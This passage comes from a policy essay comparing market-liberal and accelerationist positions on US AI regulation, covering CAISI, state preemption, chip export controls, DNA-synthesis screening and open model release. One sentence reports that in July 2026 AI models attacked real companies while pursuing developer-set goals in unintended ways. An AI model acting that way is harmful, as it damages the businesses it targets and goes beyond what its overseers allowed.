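The rule would have placed very little burden on business. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. Companies that commented on the proposal suggested changes to its details but did not oppose the basic idea.

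The legal basis is a bigger problem, and events in 2026 made it look worse. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", so the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, also threatened to make Anthropic give way on the contract terms by using the Defense Production Act, which Hammond had valued as a way to obtain information. Winter and Bullock cite this dispute to explain why they don't recommend wider emergency powers, even though such powers might help in a real emergency.

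Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law that requires reports and authorises nothing else. Hammond's argument for disclosure would apply equally well to that law, and a later president would find the law harder to use for something different.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond's most ambitious proposal came earlier, in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an essay for Politico in May 2023. He was worried that a few companies were racing to build systems that nobody fully understood. He wanted the government to:

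- bring the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety procedures;
- build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- make the companies collaborate on safety research, and require them to train and test risky models in those secure centres;
- give academics access to the inner workings of large models;
- run its own computing platform, so that it would depend less on the companies.

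Parts of this are ordinary science policy, and the government has done something similar on a small scale. The National Science Foundation's shared AI computing programme has supported more than 600 research teams, according to the Wilson Center. But giving researchers access to shared computers falls far short of being able to examine a company's best model from the inside.

The third item is far from market liberalism. If a company may train a risky model only in a government building, the government effectively decides whether the model gets built, as it would under licensing. It would also give the most powerful AI to the state, which Hammond feared might become despotic in his Leviathan essays a few months later. By 2024, in his theses, he recommended only safety tests and disclosures for the leading labs, which he described as a light touch.

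Others use the same comparison for a very different project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the government would take over AGI development around 2027 or 2028 and spend trillions of dollars on it. Winter and Bullock compare such a takeover to staying up all night before an exam. They think officials who prepare early will have better options than a last-minute takeover, and will be more competent at running one if it proves necessary.

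### Hiring, buying and procedure

Ordinary agencies will also need AI to handle the extra work that Hammond expects AI to bring them. He argues that this requires "firmware-level" reforms, meaning changes to the basic rules for how an agency hires, what it can buy, how it makes decisions and how it is organised. He thought a Biden-era directive on the government's use of AI made matters worse. Every extra layer of review slows agencies' adoption of AI, which in his view raises the risk that government as a whole will fail.

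Winter and Bullock attribute the government's shortage of AI experts to low pay, outdated hiring procedures and a lack of urgency. They suggest creating a reserve corps of private experts for the government to call on in an emergency, and changing the law that lets agencies borrow staff from other organisations so that it also covers companies. They also recommend hiring more experts than current rules require, because nobody can recruit and train a good team in the middle of a crisis.

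The Action Plan's proposals are more modest. Agencies would lend each other AI specialists, choose from a common catalogue of approved models, and give a frontier model to every employee whose work might benefit. This part of the plan has gone relatively well. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes USAi, a free platform where federal agencies can try AI models, and a military platform that had passed 1.5 million users by June 2026.

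But giving people chatbots doesn't change the government's underlying procedures, and most of the ones Hammond wanted to change are still in place. Congress's auditors found that four agencies, including the one that runs USAi, were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. Agencies can now buy AI easily from large suppliers, but the Wilson Center says a young company may need to raise money twice in the time it takes to win one government contract.

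His opposition to extra review before agencies adopt AI is also in tension with his later warning that untested agents on government systems might have secret loyalties. One team of experts could resolve this by testing each model thoroughly once, so every agency could rely on the result. CAISI is the obvious candidate, so its troubles also affect agencies that have nothing to do with AI safety.

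### Germs, software and chips

Stricter testing of American models can't stop someone from misusing a foreign model or one that anyone can download. Ball therefore wants defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. He expects the administration to find that it has an immense amount of work to do on biosecurity.

Much of that work concerns companies that make DNA to order from genetic sequences that researchers send them. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A 2024 framework requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that say they screen orders. The Action Plan calls for enforcing screening instead of relying on suppliers' word, and for a way to share information about suspicious customers, since someone turned away by one company can otherwise try another. The Johns Hopkins Center for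 Health Security calls both this screening and CAISI's biological testing important, and notes that chatbots pose different risks from specialised models of biology.

This is the kind of targeted rule market liberals say they want, since it applies at one narrow point and leaves most research alone. But it binds only people who spend federal money. A privately funded terrorist could still use a careless supplier, and only a law covering every supplier would close that gap.

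Ball also wants better biosurveillance, meaning systems that detect outbreaks early. *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection of proposals from the Institute for Progress, recommends more metagenomic sequencing. Laboratories would read all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and could notice a new germ without knowing in advance what to look for. This could also detect natural epidemics, so it would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

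Software needs similar work. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, many of them critical. Whoever finds a flaw first can fix it or exploit it, and many water and power companies have little money for repairs. Ball thinks government is well placed to coordinate the patching. *The Launch Sequence* proposes using AI to rewrite old open-source software in programming languages that prevent many common flaws.

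In July 2026 the White House created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on such flaws. Its announcement did not name CAISI among the agencies taking part. CISA, the main civilian cyber-defence agency, had been losing people. In December 2025, Government Executive (2025) reported major workforce changes there. CISA's parent department was reassigning some employees to border security and deportations.

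Chip export controls divide market liberals more than anything else on the list. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters say that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which officials can count, whereas a stolen algorithm fits on a memory stick. Hammond argues in his theses that the most robust forms of AI governance will involve hardware and infrastructure. The Institute for Progress has opposed selling better Nvidia chips to China.

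Opponents of export controls make the usual case for free trade and add a strategic argument. Controls cost American companies revenue that they could spend on research, and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser until March 2026, preferred to keep the world using American technology. Controls can also require a lot of surveillance. The Action Plan, which Sacks signed, suggests using features that reveal where a chip is, and asks intelligence officials to help find smuggled chips. A government that can locate every advanced chip abroad could use the same tool at home.

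The disagreement partly depends on how soon AI will become decisive. Delaying China matters a great deal if that happens within a few years. If it takes decades, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have helped that industry find customers. The Trump administration's policy has been mixed. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, but the Wilson Center found no major revision of the Biden-era controls by the following August.

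### What happened to the Action Plan

The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan and checked each against public evidence. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Nine were still in progress, and nobody could verify the other 33 from public information.

| Subject | What the plan proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
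| Evaluation | CAISI tests frontier models and recruits leading researchers | Reports on Chinese models; then an order to stop publishing, and no permanent director |
| Government use of AI | Shared catalogue of models; access for employees | Platforms running; little evidence of better purchasing |
| DNA synthesis | Enforced screening; suppliers share information | No public sign of the new enforcement or of a sharing system |
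| Software flaws | Agencies share known flaws with companies | Gold Eagle clearing house, July 2026 |

These figures slightly overstate the plan's success, because a department can often satisfy a recommendation by publishing a document. The Wilson Center found the least progress where success depends on construction, money from Congress or agreement with other parties. The gap on DNA screening is harder to excuse, since the plan clearly set out what was missing and the work doesn't require construction, though some of that work may be secret.

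On security, the White House also stopped following its own plan. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in July that the plan's emphasis on national security now seemed prescient, but that the administration's response had veered away from the plan and was causing uncertainty in the market.

### Information first

Winter and Bullock give the fullest defence of this half of the programme in an essay that the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026. The essay rests on four assumptions: AI might change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, nobody knows what it will be able to do, government will have to oversee it somehow, and building the institutions to do that takes years. They therefore conclude that government should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate well.

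Winter and Bullock's main historical warning is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress tried to regulate digital home taping early, but personal computers made most of the law obsolete almost immediately. They would therefore begin with powers to gather information, which remain useful when the technology changes.

They want companies to publish some information, so that outside researchers can look for mistakes, and to report other information only to the government. Confidential reports can contain more, if the agency receiving them can keep them safe and understand them. Winter and Bullock think the federal government should collect these reports, because most states have neither the security nor the staff. Audits would follow once the reporting system worked.

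They would also protect more whistleblowers than California does. A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect anyone at an AI company who warned the government of a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. That would matter for a model like Mythos, which a company could probably have legally released without warning.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping with so great a change would justify the cost. Their reasoning holds for modest sums. Matching the British institute's budget, for example, would cost about $70 million more a year. At a 5 percent chance of success, that is worth spending if success would prevent more than $1.4 billion in damage.

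But money isn't the only cost. A more complete test is

$$pB > M + qA$$

where $p$ is the chance that the new capacity helps, $B$ is the benefit if it does, $M$ is the money, $q$ is the chance that officials later abuse the capacity, and $A$ is the damage they would do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an abuse that costs $20 billion. That adds $2 billion to the right-hand side, nearly thirty times the extra money for CAISI. These figures are invented, but they show why a libertarian can accept everything that Winter and Bullock write about budgets and still object.

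### Does capacity prevent heavy-handed rule?

Ball recalls that people who worked on AI policy spent three years trying to make officials aware of AI's risks early enough that they wouldn't overreact later. Winter and Bullock also predict that a better-informed government will need less force in an emergency. Libertarians answer that officials will find other uses for whatever capacity they have. Winter and Bullock state this objection themselves, writing that regulators given a hammer may start to imagine nails.

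Both camps cite nuclear energy. Libertarians argue that regulation made nuclear power stations so expensive that the country burned fossil fuels instead. Winter and Bullock agree, and write that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But they add that nobody sensible would leave nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI may have military uses of similar importance.

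The history of American nuclear regulation doesn't fit either account very well. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, which soon knew more about nuclear energy than any other civilian body in the world. The same law gave the government a monopoly of nuclear fuel and strict control over nuclear information, so an expert agency began with heavy-handed rules. In 1954 Congress relaxed those rules and let private companies run reactors under licence. Expertise helped because the commission could judge whether a private reactor was safe.

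The commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, and critics thought this made it too lenient. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new regulator kept much of the expertise but had no duty to promote the industry, and new reactors became slow and costly to approve. High interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also hurt nuclear power. Still, Congress thought the regulator's attitude mattered, and in 2024 it told the regulator to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology.

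So expertise made lighter rules possible in 1954, but it didn't prevent stricter ones after 1974. The regulators' legal duties mattered more than their expertise. An AI agency whose only duty is to prevent harm would probably become stricter too, however good its staff.

The events of June 2026 give each camp some support. The Commerce Department used an export control, a power meant to keep technology from foreigners, to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and withdrew it within the month. That is the diversion of power that libertarians predict. But CAISI was sidelined at the time, and Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI, so the government used its authority with very little knowledge of the technology. Keeping CAISI weak did not take away the power that officials already had.

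Britain's institute has far more money than CAISI and tests the same companies' models, but it cannot block a release, and its testing has not led to anything like the American restrictions. That suggests a government can learn a lot about AI without immediately trying to control it. The comparison is rough, though, because Britain has fewer frontier developers, so its ministers have been less tempted to impose restrictions.

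The government could also misuse what it learns about models. The Action Plan would have the government buy frontier language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and has CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. An office that can test whether a model can help make a weapon can also test which political opinions it expresses, and a president could use those results to punish a company. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to prevent abuse. This is the weakest part of their argument, because in 2026 the White House itself silenced CAISI and the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

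A law could provide better protection. Congress could give CAISI a fixed list of dangers to test for, a director whom the president can't dismiss without cause, and a duty to publish its findings, except details that would help an attacker. Congress could leave the power to stop a release with a different body, which would have to persuade a court. The courts might strike down the limit on dismissal, since the Supreme Court has grown more hostile to such limits. The duty to publish would be easier to defend, and it would have made the order of June 2026 unlawful.

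## Where do these writers part from accelerationists?

Accelerationists want companies to develop and release AI as fast as possible, and regard safety rules as a greater danger than AI itself. Hammond and Ball agree with them about much of the economy and have often sided with them in Washington, but disagree with them about safety rules for the few companies that build the most capable models.

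### Common ground

Both camps think that technology has made people richer and healthier and that regulation has limited those gains. Hammond writes in his ninety-five theses for the Foundation for American Innovation that a person can be an accelerationist about housing, transport, health care and space and still worry about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants the United States to build the thousand nuclear power stations that President Nixon proposed in 1973. Both camps use Hayek's knowledge problem to argue against central planning and dislike the EU AI Act.

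They also fought SB 1047 together. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill. Ball criticised it and, with two others, drafted a federal bill to stop states from passing anything similar. One of the three announced the draft in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* and described laws like SB 1047 as de facto bans on open research and publishing.

### Accelerationists and free-market analysts

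In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He believes markets and technology reinforce each other in an endless upward spiral, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused. He writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". He also describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

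David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, makes a more political case. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the pessimists' predictions had been wrong, because several companies had models of similar ability and none was pulling ahead. That October he accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would protect it from competitors. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked a year later why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission.

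Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute often reach similar conclusions about particular bills, but they argue from innovation policy. Thierer has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try out a new technology unless officials can show that it does serious harm. He credits this approach with the success of the American internet industry. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, treats AI as a general-purpose technology and wants the law to deal with its harmful uses. Both would start with existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and add new ones to fill gaps.

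A person can accept all of that without believing that delaying AI is murder or that a catastrophe is impossible. Hammond disagrees with Thierer and Chilson mostly about whether rules should cover the uses of AI or the companies building the most advanced models, while Andreessen rejects the worry about catastrophe altogether.

### Is catastrophic risk real?

Ball wrote in October 2025 that there was already enough real-world evidence to believe frontier models could give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He said nobody knew how, when or to what extent the danger would appear, but he thought it was large enough to merit "modest policy action".

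In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals of its own, and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and kill people. That argument doesn't apply to a terrorist who uses a model to design a germ, and the break-ins of July 2026 weakened it even for AI acting alone. Without being alive or hating anyone, models attacked real companies while pursuing goals that their developers had set, in ways the developers hadn't intended.

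Sacks's argument from competition has a similar gap. If five companies have equally capable models, none can easily dominate the others, which eases worries about concentrated power. But a criminal then has five possible suppliers and may need only the least careful one.

Andreessen's argument about lost lives has some merit, because delaying a useful medicine does kill people. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a safety rule delays it by one month. About 83,000 people would die because of the delay. To save lives on balance, the rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by more than about one in 1,200. With a ten-year delay, 10 million people would die, and the rule would have to lower the chance by more than ten percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can share Andreessen's concern about delay, oppose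 heavy regulation because of it, and still support a light rule. Andreessen gives no estimate of the risk, so he can't show that the light rule would lose more lives than it saves.

Marc Andreessen's claim was about deceleration, but 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports it as a claim about regulation. Some regulation causes almost no delay, such as a rule that makes a company publish a document it has already written.

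### Speed or direction

Hammond calls "accelerate vs. decelerate" a false choice because it treats technology as a road that people travel faster or slower. He compares innovation to "a search down branching paths". If advanced AI is a Great Filter, a barrier that few civilisations survive, he thinks survival depends more on which path people take than on how fast they go, "except insofar as speed collapses our window to shift paths".

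For example, one company might build separate tools for chemistry, medicine and engineering, while another builds a single system that improves itself. If both make progress at the same rate, someone who looks only at speed can't tell them apart.

An accelerationist can answer that if nobody knows which approach is safe, thousands of competing companies will find it sooner than a committee will, and if one approach turns out badly, people can invent a fix. This is essentially Andreessen's belief that more technology can fix technology's problems. The argument is persuasive when mistakes are local, as when a bad start-up loses its investors' money and everyone else learns from it. It is much weaker when a single mistake could hurt everyone, because there may be no chance to try again.

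Hammond's qualification about speed is a bigger concession than he admits, though. If going fast leaves too little time to change direction, speed matters a great deal, and some people who want to slow AI down would say this has always been their point. Hammond and Ball don't usually call for a slowdown. They mostly want to use the available time better, which works only if there is enough of it.

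### Open release and the surveillance state

Andreessen argued in his June 2023 essay that open-source AI should spread freely and compete with the big companies. Hammond also sees great benefits in open models. In 2024 he wrote that none had yet been dangerous, that restricting them could slow the spread of defensive tools, and that trying to restrict what is already cheap or widely available is pointless in a free society.

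Hammond makes an exception for the most capable models. He compares releasing them openly to releasing an exotic animal into the wild, which he notes "is a felony." In the spring of 2024, he predicted that within two years frontier models would be able to do things that even many open-source advocates would agree were too dangerous to release openly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared within that time.

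Elsewhere in the theses he argues that open release could produce the surveillance state that accelerationists fear. He gives the argument in one sentence, but it has several steps:

1. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards.
2. A few of those users will do serious harm.
3. Frightened voters will demand protection.
4. Officials can no longer control the model, so they watch the people who might be using it.

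Hammond therefore thinks that "maximally democratized AI" could hasten the arrival of an AI Leviathan. His earlier essays used American airports after 2001 to illustrate steps like these.

Accelerationists have three replies. Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI is so easy to copy that stopping its spread would take a surveillance state that monitored every computer. He also argued that defenders can use AI just as attackers can, and wanted the government to help them do so. The third reply is that if only a few companies have powerful AI, a government can pressure all of them at once, and citizens will have nothing comparable with which to resist.

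The argument about monitoring every computer is a strong objection to banning small models, but Hammond doesn't propose that. A government can find out whether one of a handful of companies is about to publish the weights of its best model without watching ordinary citizens. AI is better at defending software, which companies can patch, than at defending against disease. The concern about concentrated power is harder for Hammond to answer, and it is one reason Ball wants to keep open models legal. Neither has explained how to keep the most dangerous models out of general circulation without leaving them to a few companies and the state.

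The conflict may ease over time. If capabilities get cheaper as fast as Ball expects, withholding a model's weights mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. A year's delay is very valuable if companies use it to fix the flaws that Mythos found, but a permanent ban would require the enforcement that Andreessen describes.

### Do the leading labs need oversight?

The main accelerationist objection to oversight is regulatory capture. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so they may welcome rules that ruin smaller rivals. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen compared these large companies to the bootleggers who benefited when sincere Baptists campaigned for Prohibition.

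Hammond replies that the safety tests and disclosures he wants are neither regulatory capture nor a real barrier to entry, because complying costs so little compared with computing. A rough calculation supports him. Ball's draft federal law would require a company to publish a safety framework only if it had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research in three years. If writing and maintaining the framework cost $5 million a year, probably a high estimate, it would add 1.5 percent to the smallest covered company's spending. The objection is more serious for licensing, where a rival might wait months for approval, and for thresholds that lawmakers later lower.

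A company's motives are also a poor guide to whether a danger exists. Anthropic might benefit from a disclosure law and still be right about the risk. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, would benefit from fewer rules, but that doesn't make its arguments wrong either.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

"Building a unified superintelligence is an ideological goal, not a fait accompli," Hammond writes. He thinks that AI in general will spread whatever anyone does, but that people could use it to cure diseases and develop fusion power without building such a system. He lists "If I didn't, someone else would" among the convenient excuses for corporate wrongdoing.

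Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". He describes the spiral of markets and technology as unending, but also says people must deliberately propel technology to keep it going. A spiral that needs their help is not inevitable, so his view is closer to Hammond's than it first appears. Both treat propelling technology as a choice, but they disagree about whether people should do it.

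Sacks and other officials rely more on rivalry with China. They argue that if an American company holds back, a Chinese one will go ahead. This argument is stronger now than in 2024, when Hammond wrote that two or three American companies were driving the race, because Chinese models have become good enough for the US government to test their cyber skills. Automated research is another difficulty for Hammond, since a company that only wants faster research might end up with a superintelligent system without having made an ideological decision to build one. Ball, who thinks superintelligence within 20 years is very likely, seems to have less faith than Hammond that anyone will choose not to build it.

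Still, some companies have made superintelligence their explicit goal. Ball points to Safe Superintelligence, Inc., which doesn't plan to release any product until it has built superintelligence.

When Sacks asks about permission, he is right that no law stops a worried company from slowing down by itself. But it would lose customers and investors to companies that carried on, and antitrust law may discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down together. Hammond's x-ray glasses pose the same problem. Sacks's question still challenges executives who describe their own products as a mortal danger, and Hammond makes much the same complaint in his remark about excuses.

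### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a position between the camps in *My Techno-Optimism*, an essay published a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to deaths. But he thought AI was different because it could replace humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. He put the chance that it would cause human extinction at roughly 10 percent.

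Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc, or defensive acceleration (the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic). Under this approach, people would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filtration, early disease detection, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. He hoped that a world with good defences would not need a powerful government or a dominant company to keep it safe.

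Hammond wants to speed up defensive technology for the same reason, and Ball's proposals on disease surveillance and software patches fit easily into Buterin's programme. Buterin also shares Hammond's view that direction matters more than speed. He is closer to the accelerationists in distrusting central authority, and he would rather many people had capable AI than a few.

These defences may not be ready in time, however, because replacing the ventilation in a country's schools takes years and developers can release a new model in a day. In a second essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if AI advanced faster than the defences. He preferred to start with liability rules, but if they were too weak, he suggested building industrial AI chips that would run only with regular approval from several international bodies. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power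 by 90 percent or more for a year or two at a critical moment. Ball has warned that this kind of control over computing would be dangerous in itself. Buterin's position is between the two camps in normal times, but in an emergency he would restrict AI much more than Hammond or Ball would.

### The moratorium of 2025

These disagreements lead to different positions on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Someone who objects only to a patchwork of state rules should be content with one national rule, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will want to block the state rules without replacing them.

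In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from making or enforcing AI-specific regulations, with some exceptions, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Thierer had proposed such a pause a year earlier. He called it a learning period, after Congress's similar rule for commercial spaceflight. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the measure, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

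Because Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving extra federal broadband money. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

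The main objection was that Congress would stop states from acting on AI and offer nothing in return. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, the New York State Senate's reply to Thierer and Kevin Frazier, complained that states would have been unable to act for ten years even if there were no federal standards and AI did measurable harm. Twenty states already had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns.

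### Ball's alternative

Ball was working in the White House during this fight. He left in August and published his own proposal on 2 October, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He accepted the idea of a learning period but shortened it to three years, limited it to a few subjects, and paired it with new duties for companies. The text of the law, Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, contains two such duties:

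- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or using a model.
- A developer with at least 25 million monthly American users, if minors might use its products, would have to publish a "model spec" explaining how it wants its models to behave and what it does to protect children. So would any company that makes a language model mainly for children.

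The FTC would enforce both. The industry would take on permanent duties in exchange for a three-year pause on state laws.

The first duty depends on spending, so it would cover a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing and which California's SB 53 regulates more lightly. Ball's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's in several ways. It includes theft of unreleased weights even if nobody is hurt, and the first time a model crosses a danger threshold in the company's own framework. But each company would write its own commitments about whom to tell after an incident and decide how much to use outside evaluators, so the draft, like SB 53, is weak when a company promises little.

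During the pause, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health if those duties regulated how companies develop, train, test or release models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, civil rights, privacy and injury. They could still regulate users of AI, such as therapists and schools, and decide what their own agencies bought.

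The pause on state disclosure laws is the most awkward part of Ball's proposal. He had supported SB 53, which Newsom signed just days earlier, and said his proposed federal duty was based on it. Yet his draft might have stopped California from enforcing it. He says in the essay that states could not enact such laws, but under the draft they could not "adopt or enforce" them, and it is unclear whether an existing law would count as "new". A reply under the essay on Hyperdimensional, evidently by Ball, defends including disclosure on the grounds that conflicting mandates would be a nuisance and that a badly written one can effectively become regulation, as when a climate law makes a company report how much fossil fuel it has replaced with solar power.

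Ball called AI preemption "a conceptually mangled thing" and cited Charlie Bullock's point that it works best where people already agree on the right rules. He admitted it is hard to know what to preempt without knowing what to do instead. But he thought state laws were so many and varied that they would limit AI even if they didn't conflict, and that it would be a matter of luck whether those limits were wise.

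A follower of Hayek might have expected him to prefer state rules, because when nobody knows the best rule, fifty legislatures can try different ones and learn from the results. But a company usually sells the same model everywhere, so one large state's rule for developers can end up applying nationwide. That is a good reason for a single national rule on how companies build frontier models. It is a weaker reason to stop states from restricting algorithmic pricing, which has little to do with catastrophic risk and where a company could more easily follow different rules in different states.

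### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Reason (2025), the libertarian magazine, reported that Representatives Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed this as federal overreach. Preemption therefore divided people who favour small government. Charlie Bullock (2025) wrote in Lawfare that the division of power between Washington and the states was too complex to settle "in a single stroke".

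Meanwhile, the White House was circulating a six-page draft order. According to the transcription in *Rumored Trump EO*, the draft said California had passed its disclosure law on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a significant catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", which closely resembles Sacks's complaint about Anthropic a month earlier. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, notes that the draft's plan to challenge state laws in court also resembles a policy paper from Andreessen Horowitz. The draft gave Sacks a leading role in preparing a federal law.

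The two camps directly disagreed about the law. The White House dismissed it as speculation, but Ball had supported it and used it as a model. The draft also contradicted the administration's own AI Action Plan, which Ball had drafted and Sacks had signed. The plan called for government experts to test whether models could help with biological weapons, and there would be no reason to do that if catastrophic risk were pure speculation.

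Trump signed a revised order on 11 December. The published text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), omits the sentence about speculation and criticises only Colorado's law by name. It also tells officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most rules about data centres, or states' own use of AI. But the signed order kept most of the machinery:

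- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state ones.

A president generally can't override state law by order, as LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) pointed out when a draft of the order leaked, so the order works mostly through lawsuits and federal funding. Trump, like Ball, wanted a single national standard, but he began to act against the states before any federal standard existed. Ball's draft would have created the federal duty and the pause on state laws together.

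| Attempt | What states would lose | What developers would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing new | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Ball's draft, October 2025 | New duties on developers in four areas, for three years | Publish safety frameworks and model specs | Published as a proposal |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money, and any cases the task force wins | Nothing yet | Signed |
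| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Publish frameworks and undergo audits | In committee |

By late November 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law. The FTC had proposed a statement in July arguing that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, and Colorado had replaced its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers", a phrase almost identical to one in Ball's draft. The bill applies this ban to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

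In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Ball would then get little of what he wanted from preemption, because the strictest large state could still set the rule for everyone. Trahan's party takes control of the House in January 2027, so market liberals may have to choose between a federal disclosure law with little preemption and no federal law.

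### Money

Hammond claimed in 2024 that the accelerationist lobby in Washington "vastly outstrips" the lobby for AI safety. The first large campaign funds were consistent with his claim. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

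Those are opening contributions, and they leave out the charities that fund AI safety research and advocacy. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile article in the Stanford Review, describes these charities, along with political committees and research groups, as a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, answers that industry insiders and political groups are promoting that story for their own reasons, though he agrees that many safety groups are well funded. Neither article settles which side has more influence, because grants to researchers are hard to compare with spending on election advertisements.

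### Who crosses the line

| Measure | Hammond and Ball | Andreessen and Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Ball opposed it | Andreessen's firm opposed it |
| Published safety frameworks | Hammond wants disclosure by the leading labs; Ball drafted a federal duty | Sacks blamed state rules on fear-mongering; Andreessen lists "risk management" among the enemy's slogans |
| Pausing state AI laws | Hammond wants states to avoid a patchwork; Ball would trade a three-year pause for disclosure | Sacks backed the moratorium |
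| Open release of the most capable models | Hammond thinks some will be too dangerous; Ball doesn't want to rule it out | Andreessen wants open-source AI to spread freely |
| Government tests of frontier models | Both support them | Sacks signed the plan that gave this work to CAISI |
| Control of AI chips | Hammond thinks the most robust governance involves hardware | Sacks preferred to keep the world using American technology |

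The two groups overlap, and some positions have changed over time. Ball's 2024 bill against laws like SB 1047 was closer to what accelerationists wanted than his October 2025 draft was. Andreessen Horowitz moved in the other direction. In December 2025, two years after the manifesto, it published a plan for federal AI legislation that included a national transparency standard for models. Cowen funds research on AI safety, but on policy he is closer to Sacks than to Ball.

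Hammond has taken positions on both sides. His 2023 Manhattan Project proposal was stricter than most of what safety advocates were asking Congress for. A year later he wrote that libertarians and accelerationists, whatever their faults, had "a far more realistic conception of AI and government" than the average progressive. He also argued that the more a person expected AI to go badly by default, the more they should favour a second Trump term, because Trump was so unpredictable.

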